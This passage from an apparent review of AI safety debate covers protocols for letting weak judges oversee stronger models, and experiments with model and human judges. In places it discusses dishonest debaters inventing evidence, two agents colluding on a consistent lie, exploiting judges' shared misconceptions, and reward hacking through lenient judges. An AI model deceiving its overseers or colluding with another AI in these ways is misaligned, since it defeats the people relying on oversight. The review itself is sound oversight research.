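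*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim where she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can settle it. If she is right about the direction, her reward increases with the size of Bob's error.

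Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 10 points. If she does the same again, Bob will be off by about one point, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. The dishonest debater in the RSA example would now also have to show where the honest side's estimate was wrong.

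An honest Alice can lose too, because Bob may assign low probabilities to many parts of a correct argument. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. At least 15 of those 60 (a quarter) would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,000.

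Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim she makes. Under these conditions she can beat any estimator, and an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with computation comparable to hers. "Comparable" is generous, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) when Alice splits a claim into q parts, which is 512 for three parts and over a billion for ten. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem, which used a faulty definition of stability.

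Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice states whether each smaller claim is true or false. If changing only a few of these answers could reverse her conclusion, she loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the claims at random, and they debate that claim. In the drug example, Bob picks one of the 60 studies that Alice counts as support. If her conclusion is false, at least 15 of them don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim without knowing which ones are false.

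The chance that one debate catches a lie shrinks with each level of the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 4³ = 64, so about 190 repeated debates would catch the lie 95% of the time. If every claim splits into 90 parts, the full argument has 729,000 smallest claims. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both agents on every question, whatever the other does, while prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average.

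Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but can't inspect how people reach them. The number of judgements needed, including Bob's predictions of human judgement, grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. Doubly-efficient debate can use only one real judgement because Bob predicts the rest. Stability therefore limits what efficient debate can do, and long chains of reasoning in which every link matters still require many judgements, real or predicted.

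Another objection is that debate needs two equally able agents, at least one of them truthful. Having one model play both sides makes the agents equal but doesn't make either truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge sometimes needs only one AI. If an argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion survives a small share of wrong human answers, the judge can check a random sample of those answers and still detect a false conclusion. A second debater may therefore be least necessary for stable arguments. However, the method requires an exact description of the whole computation at the start, while the agents in Li and colleagues' protocol build their argument as they go.

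### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. One debater, Alice, writes out a complete computation, the other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, with log₂(s) identifying the step Bob named and the other three giving that step's two inputs and its output. For about a million steps, that is at most 23 bits.

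The computation can be the judge's own reasoning. Alice simulates how the judge would evaluate an ordinary debate, and Bob points to one mistake in the simulation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this method to prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question, are essentially those in PSPACE.

They say the judge needs to read about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, whatever its complexity. But by their formula, the number also depends on how long the judge's reasoning would be. If it took a trillion steps, the judge would need about 43 bits, which is still very few. The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads anything. If a judge misreads each of 23 bits 1% of the time, they will misread at least one in about 21% of debates. Reading the bits twice would reduce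 careless errors but wouldn't correct a misunderstanding.

### When the judge is wrong

These theorems treat the judge's answers to the smallest questions as correct by definition. They guarantee the verdict the judge would reach after working through the whole argument, but that verdict may be false. If the judge would still be wrong after unlimited study, debate reaches the same wrong verdict faster.

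Random mistakes are easier to handle. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among human raters. In one example, a debater, Alice, reviews research on caffeine and learning and predicts a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. If her opponent, Bob, objects, several human raters check the study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find the flaw. This works efficiently as long as small changes in people's answers cause only small changes in the conclusion.

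Asking people again doesn't help when they are wrong in the same way each time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human judge as a function that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, and requires the whole argument to remain safe when some of those probabilities are systematically wrong. Irving added in a comment that human bias can break this condition before debate is involved, and gave people's optimism about new safety schemes as an example. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines the argument a developer would need to make for a system trained with debate, requires a limit on systematic error but does not specify how low it must be.

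Mistaken verdicts can do more damage when the debaters are still learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know how the judge decides and must learn this from its verdicts. If they would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge before learning to answer correctly, then with k wrong verdicts, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k on some problems. With d = 20 and k = 100, that is on the order of 2,000. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, 100 wrong labels would cause about 100 mistakes plus a smaller term. Debaters see only a verdict on one exchange of arguments, not the correct answer.

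Lechner and colleagues also constructed a problem on which two opposed debaters can each follow a strategy that is optimal by its own measure and still be wrong half the time. Two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake on it. Lechner and colleagues suggest studying cooperation further. But this result assumes that both debaters aim for the right answer, which is what safety debate is supposed to bring about. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected the idea, because two dishonest agents could agree on a consistent lie and nobody would expose it.

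Several randomly chosen people could also judge by majority vote, as Irving and colleagues suggested, perhaps with more weight given to the better judges. Voting helps less when judges share the same errors, as with panels of models. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that even when errors are independent, a larger jury does worse if each judge is right less than half the time. Nine independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only about 27% of the time. A jury is therefore least useful against a widespread misconception, such as the belief that 9 is prime, and a dishonest debater would look for such misconceptions.

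### The ability a judge still needs

In these theories, a judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, or even understand all of it. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The agents have narrowed their disagreement to one step. They agree that a certain object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the object is unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still see that Alice is wrong, because the object's uniqueness follows from what the agents agree on.

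The judge still has to see how the smaller claims combine into the larger one, as with the additions in the prime example, and to hold each agent to its line of argument. Most importantly, it has to be right about the last claim in dispute. By the definition of stability, if the judge's probability of being wrong about any of the smallest claims is at most ε, the conclusion of an argument with d levels has at most a ρᵈε probability of being wrong. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a 0.1% error rate on the smallest claims could become 6.4% for the conclusion, and a 1% error rate could become 64%. Independent mistakes would usually increase the error much less, but shared misconceptions might increase it this much.

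The judge must therefore, at minimum, be highly accurate on small questions, including those that a skilled opponent has chosen because people tend to get them wrong. Irving and colleagues expected readers to worry about whether people could judge statements full of words they don't understand. They left it to experiments to test whether people, or the language models that stand in for them, are good enough.

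## Debate experiments with weaker model judges

The simplest debate experiments involve no training. Researchers have existing models argue about questions with known answers and count how often a weaker model reaches the right verdict. The results appear to conflict because the judges were weak in different ways.

### Judges that couldn't read the text

In the 2024 experiments of Khan and colleagues, the judge's only disadvantage was that it could not read the story being debated. The set-up, including certified quotations from the story, was the same as in Michael and colleagues' experiments, except that the debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. Judges that could read the story reached about 92%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between judges with no help and judges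 with the story.

Much of that gain came from the quotations. The judge did better when the debaters could only quote the story than when they could both quote and argue. It did worse when they could only argue, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story to support that answer.

GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debates more accurately than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, regardless of the debaters' skill. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse when debates ran beyond two rounds.

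Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, mainly by generating many drafts of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants. The debate result is mildly encouraging for training, which would also make debaters more persuasive.

### Judges that see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held without a hidden text. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater, and four judges of different strengths. On the three reading tasks, debate again beat answering without the article for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves.

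On the mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, where nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy with assigned answers. Compared with the judge answering alone, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one.
- GPT-3.5 did better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and noted that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no capability gap to overcome. The two judges of intermediate strength showed a small benefit from debate or none.

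They also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often even though the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Half of the 12 errors on TruthfulQA came from ambiguous questions, which a dishonest debater could interpret to suit its answer.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or made the judge perform worse. Kenton and colleagues suspected that a weak judge then trusts its own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. They also suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but gives them little practice at judging arguments.

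Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy, where the judge mostly followed the consultant, with open debate, where an opponent had to attack whatever answer the first debater chose. The judge rejected far more of the wrong answers in open debate, but it also rejected some of the right ones.

The trade is often bad for overall accuracy. On the questions where nothing was hidden, the debater chose the right answer 84% of the time. If the opponent's attacks lower the judge's accuracy by 5 points when the debater is right, they must raise it by about 26 points when the debater is wrong to keep overall accuracy the same. Across all these questions, open debate was about as accurate as open consultancy with the strongest judge and less accurate with weaker ones. Open debate would still be the safer source of training rewards because it rewards wrong answers less often.

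Part of the problem is that the opponent had to object even when the first debater was right. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose freely, so that they could agree.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested this design in 2026. Their proposer-critic debate has four steps:

1. The proposer solves a problem and gives its answer.
2. The critic reads the answer, says whether it agrees, and gives its reasons.
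3. Both write two rounds of simultaneous rebuttals.
4. The judge reads the problem and the whole exchange, and decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

The problems were 976 programming contest tasks and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests check the programs, and puzzle answers must match the correct grid exactly.

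The main comparison is with open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues also tested two shorter formats, one with only the answer and one with the answer and the critic's first message but no rebuttals.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured judges' performance by macro-F1, which doesn't reward a judge for accepting everything. They calculated that a judge that accepted all of Claude Opus 4.6's puzzle answers would be 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

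The table gives macro-F1 for five pairs of models. The critic's scores follow from the verdict counts that Elasky and colleagues report.

| Debater and judge | Share of problems each solves | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 points |
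| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programming) | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 |

Debate led by 14 to 16 points for three pairs. For the other two pairs, the lead was too small to distinguish from zero, but the experiment could have missed a real gain of 3 to 5 points.

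Where debate helped, it mostly did so by making the judge accept fewer wrong answers. On the 120 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 22 wrong answers after consultancy and 10 after debate, and it rejected almost no correct ones in either format. Accepting wrong answers is also the error that leads to reward hacking in RLAIF.

When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it also often rejected correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself. The critic's agreement persuaded it to accept many of them.

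More advice from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the programming tasks, each defending its own answer, Qwen3.5-35B's score did not change significantly and Qwen3-4B's fell by 5.6 points.

### When the critic helps

The capability gap between judge and debater, measured by solve rates, doesn't explain which pairs gained from debate. Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B each had solve rates about 9 points lower than their debaters, but debate helped only Qwen3.5-35B.

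Every debater was more accurate as a critic than as a solver, so that difference doesn't explain the result either. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and was right about 91% of the time as a critic. gpt-oss-120B also improved, from 68% as a solver to 80% as a critic, but its judge gained nothing from its criticism.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims for itself.

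The table supports the condition that a critic must be better at the task than the judge to help it much. In the three pairs that gained, the critic's macro-F1 was 12 to 20 points higher than the judge's when the judge saw only the answer. In the Qwen3-4B pair the two scores were almost equal, and gpt-oss-20B was a better classifier than its critic.

To test the condition on the judge, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program on an input or testing the proposed rule against the puzzle's examples. The three judges that gained did their own checking in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 67% to 53%, and to 25% when the judge saw only the critic's first message.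 These two judges tended to repeat what the critic had said without testing it.

In one programming task, a critic helped the judge find an error. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program reported failure only if *s* was smaller than *n* or above the maximum. But a tree with three nodes can't have a sum below 5, because the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two subtrees each have size at least 1. Qwen3.5-35B, judging without a critic, ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the lower limit, the judge wrote its own test with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found the error and rejected the program.

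In another task, gpt-oss-20B failed to use a correct objection. The critic noticed that the proposer's program was wrong when the input was 0. The judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for that input, but the program had no such rule. The judge gave its verdict with 99% confidence.

Critics also invent errors. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that updated a counter, then reported a bug. It repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the missing line. Critics wrongly rejected correct answers in 3–11% of programming cases but in under 2% of puzzle cases. A false claim about a program can sound convincing to a judge that doesn't run the code, whereas the judge can test a false claim about a puzzle's rule against several examples.

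The two conditions are plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish them, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and neither held for the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. No human checked the ratings of how the judges reached their verdicts.

It is also unclear how much the judges added. The three judges that improved after reading the critic's message scored within 3 points of the critic. In the follow-up, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "rubber stamping" much of the time, even though the prompts told them to verify the answer themselves. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But if the judge mostly repeats the critic's opinion, the result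 depends on the critic being honest, which safety debate is not supposed to assume.

### Rebuttals

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of debate's benefit. For the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. With Qwen3-4B as judge, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, and its macro-F1 did not improve. Judging with a single critique is also much cheaper, at about 13 cents per Gemini answer on the puzzles, compared with 49 cents for a full debate.

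Earlier experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, and Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds didn't help even the strongest judges.

This fits poorly with the theory, in which each turn narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it. But none of these experiments required the debaters to narrow the dispute. Debaters could repeat themselves or raise new points, and no rule made them lose for abandoning an argument. Elasky and colleagues also warn that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which their experiment didn't include.

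### A stronger judge and a simpler prompt

The advantage of debate should shrink as the judge gets better at working alone. To test this, Elasky and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B as a new judge of its own finished programming debates. They also tried a simpler judge prompt than the original, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to name a specific failing input before calling a program wrong.

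| Judge | Prompt | Answer only | After consultancy | After debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Scores after debate barely changed. The lead shrank because the judge did better without a critic, either because it was a stronger model or because the simpler prompt suited it. The original prompt seems to have led the smaller judge to invent failing inputs for correct programs. Elasky and colleagues therefore treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate for this pair. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four formats, perhaps partly because this judge then wrote more verdicts that the software couldn't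 read.

For a developer who only wants accurate grades, these results support the usual advice to use a strong judge. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.80 when it saw only the answer, without a critic, which is close to the 0.83 that the smaller judge reached with a full debate. Debate is worth using when no trusted strong judge is available.

### Objections to the comparison

A reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favour debate by accident in the follow-up. If two judges guess at random, the one that splits its answers more evenly between "correct" and "incorrect" usually gets the higher macro-F1, and consultancy makes a judge say "correct" more often.

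Elasky and colleagues calculated how much of debate's lead could come from the judge accepting fewer programs. Qwen3.5-35B accepted 86.4% of the programs after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Random guessing at those rates would give scores of 0.487 and 0.498, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 points they observed. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for any judge that guesses, however often it says "correct". Debate's lead for the three pairs was between 13 and 14 points by balanced accuracy and between 8 and 11 by plain accuracy, so the difference in acceptance rates doesn't overturn the result.

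The reader's other objection, that the game isn't adversarial, is harder to answer. The critic may agree, and both models can win if it does, so the reader called the game a "scaffolded grader". The prompts also describe the exchange as a collaborative code review. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about whether criticism helps a weak judge, but very little about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, because no model had a reason to lie. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the game isn't adversarial and plan to train models on both this version and a zero-sum one.

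The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. The follow-up added three pairs on competition mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy for five of the eight pairs. On mathematics, consultancy was worse than showing the judge the bare answer, because the proposer's defence persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions. For the largest Qwen pair, debate leads consultancy by 15.5 points but the bare answer by 4.9. For gpt-oss, it leads consultancy by 6.4 points but falls slightly behind the bare answer, and the smallest pair does 5 points worse with debate than with the bare answer. On puzzles and programming, debate still beats the bare answer.

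Errors in the answer key can also reverse a result. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues blamed the benchmark, and their review found problems in 57% of its tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but its test required nine. Both debaters gave ten, the judge agreed, and the test marked them wrong. Elasky and colleagues later dropped this benchmark and several others with unreliable labels. Their explanation is credible, but the positive results come from datasets chosen after a bad result elsewhere.

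### Advisers who settle the dispute themselves

If a weak judge can't follow an argument between experts, the experts could try to reach agreement before it decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave graduate-level and expert-level multiple-choice questions to two pairs of strong models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept 620 questions that exactly one model in a pair answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, answered only 11–26% of these questions correctly without help.

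In the debate version, each adviser defended its original answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, each adviser looked for the exact point where the two arguments differed, stated how confident it was, and then kept its answer or switched to the other adviser's. The exchange stopped as soon as they agreed.

Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading two separate cases with no exchange (double consultancy), and 49.2% after debate. One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%, and the debates helped these judges only by narrowing the options to two. On the hardest questions, judges did worse than chance, scoring 35% with GPT-4o debating and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4 debating.

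The 62.1% isn't evidence of good judging either, because the advisers in effect decided the answers. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, although more than a third of those answers were wrong. A judge that always sided with the stronger adviser of each pair would have scored 64.6% on average.

This also explains why the method suits weak judges. If the advisers agree on the right answer 60% of the time, a judge that accepts whatever they agree on is right 60% of the time, however weak it is. A judge that can pick the right side of a debate only 55% of the time does better by accepting the agreed answer, while one that can do so 70% of the time does better with the debate, which preserves the disagreement for it to examine.

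The results fit this account. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and ranked the judges on each dataset by how well they did alone. On average, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. These averages cover only three datasets.

The method assumes that the advisers are honest. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both agents for honesty because they could agree on a lie, and the judge in this experiment would have accepted such a lie. Jiang and colleagues argue that debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models, but disagreement resolution removes each side's reason to expose the other's lies.

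### Small gaps and large ones

Safety debate is meant for judges far weaker than the debaters, but most of these pairs are closely related models. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate what happens as the gap between judge and debater widens. They had 13 models act as both judges and debaters, with three rounds of debate and 20 questions from each of four datasets. Higher-ranked judges did better on three of the datasets, but higher-ranked debaters did not. Engels and colleagues expected the result for debaters, because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent, and they found it promising for oversight.

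They then used the lines fitted to these results to predict how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points above the judge. Their calculation allowed for intermediate steps, in which a weak trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. The predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for their other three oversight games.

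The comparison favors debate, because a judge that picks a side at random wins half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. A success rate of 51.7% is barely above chance. That figure is also an extrapolation. The models in the debates had ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no debater was rated more than 274 points above its judge.

Debate helped a great deal on the puzzles, even though Gemini 3 Flash solved only one in eight, compared with five in eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jiang and colleagues' judges had similarly low scores, but they did no better than guessing after debate. The studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the type of question probably matters. A puzzle comes with worked examples, so a judge that could never have found the rule can still test one that somebody else proposes. A graduate chemistry question has no such examples, so the judge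 has to know whether the disputed claim is true. Gemini 3 Flash was also a fairly good grader, with a macro-F1 of 0.72 on the answers alone, so its disadvantage as a judge was much smaller than its solve rate suggests.

Debate seems to help most when the judge is weak enough to need a critic but strong enough to check what the critic says. Gemma 7B in 2024 and Qwen3-4B in 2026 were apparently too weak, while judges as strong as the debaters benefited little or did worse with debate. A person judging a far more capable system might or might not be strong enough to benefit, depending on whether the debaters can reduce their dispute to something the person can check. Experiments with small capability gaps between judge and debaters can't settle this, because they rarely produce arguments that the judge can't follow at all.

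In each of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the judge came from the same company as the debater. A judge may follow a related model's arguments more easily, which would exaggerate the benefit of debate, or it may share the critic's blind spots, which would hide some of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and planned tests with unrelated models.

They advise developers to measure the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before relying on debate, and to use debate only where the critic is clearly better. This is sensible for grading code, but it requires known answers, and safety debate is intended for questions whose answers nobody knows.

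## Debate experiments with people as judges

In safety debate, the weak judge is ultimately a person. Model judges stand in for people, so results with them matter for safety debate only if people respond to arguments similarly.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that debate could amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow arguments and give up a mistaken belief would become more accurate, while one with strong confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs, could end up further from the truth. They expected debate to work above some threshold of judge ability and fail below it, though they called this only an intuition. Because the models of 2019 were too limited for realistic debates, they suggested that people act as both debaters and judges.

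### Judges without an opinion

Michael and colleagues tested debate in 2023 with 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judges hadn't read the story under debate, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

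Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 consultants were much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. With GPT-4 as debater and consultant, debate had no advantage over consultancy (judge accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy). An opponent is most useful when the other side can lie well, so experiments with weak debaters may understate the benefit of debate.

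When judges reached the wrong verdict after debates between people, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases. The judge had missed a clear argument in 38% and had stopped too soon in a third. Better debaters might prevent some of these mistakes, but the dishonest side would also be stronger.

These judges had no reason to prefer either answer, because the stories were fictional. Their opening estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. Michael and colleagues said they had not tested judges with strong existing views, but later studies did.

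### Judges with a belief to correct

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after GPT-4o gave arguments through debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

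The danger of consultancy is clearest among judges who were right at first and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer. Only 49% of them kept their correct verdict. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but 4.7 points for sceptics, too small to distinguish from zero.

Outside an experiment, a judge usually knows which answer the AI favours and expects it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time and told them it was usually, but not always, right. Some judges read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before chatting with it, which made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but not overall. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Neither experiment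 included a real debate, but both show that it is hard for judges to do better than simply trusting a model that is usually right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the largest of these studies, with 507 participants. They chose ten technical topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant followed the same steps:

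1. They chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. In one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the other, it funded exploratory research and then gave up.
3. They read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy acting as consultant.
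4. They chose again between the specific statements.

Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges to start with a wrong belief, so that the experiment could show both corrections and new mistakes. When too many people held either the correct or the wrong general belief, the researchers removed some of those people at random.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The consultancy group's confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than the debate group's (58 to 68).

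The corrections are good evidence that people learned something from the debates, but the final accuracy is less impressive. The judges were right in 53 of 92 cases, which is within the range of chance, since random guessing would average 46. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still gave a wrong verdict. The consultancy group also had an easier start, with 48 people who held the correct general belief and 32 who held the wrong one. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in four in groups of this size.

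Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different subtopic, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not significantly better than guessing.

### Are models worse at this than people?

The model judges read the same kind of debates in two conditions. In one, they answered from what they knew. In the other, a prompt gave each judge either a correct or a wrong general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

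| Judge | No belief in the prompt | Correct or wrong belief in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The title draws a much sharper contrast between people and models than these numbers support. GPT-5.2 started at about 85% accuracy, so it could not have matched the people's gain of 16.3 points. But it removed a larger share of its errors than they did. Its error rate fell by 37%, from 15.2% to 9.6%, while theirs fell by 28%, from 58.7% to 42.4%.

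The second condition removes the head start, and there two of the five models improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro ended at 60.1%, slightly above the people. But a belief assigned in a prompt is a poor substitute for one that a person holds. The prompt asked the model to answer from an assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that stuck to its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction. GPT-5.2 probably did this. Debate improved its verdicts when it had no assigned belief, but when it had a wrong one, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

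People and models also differed in what they knew. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models could learn little from a debate, whereas a person might learn for the first time that Concorde began commercial flights in 1976. Carro and colleagues offer this explanation, which also fits Elasky and colleagues' proposal that a critic helps only when it knows better than the judge. The results may therefore reflect how much the judges knew more than whether they were people or models. Testing this would require people who already know the topics, and they might gain as little from debate as the models did.

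Weak model judges remain a concern. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fall of 6.3 points was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). On many questions, a debater persuaded Gemma to abandon the right answer. None of the three small open models gained significantly from debate in any condition.

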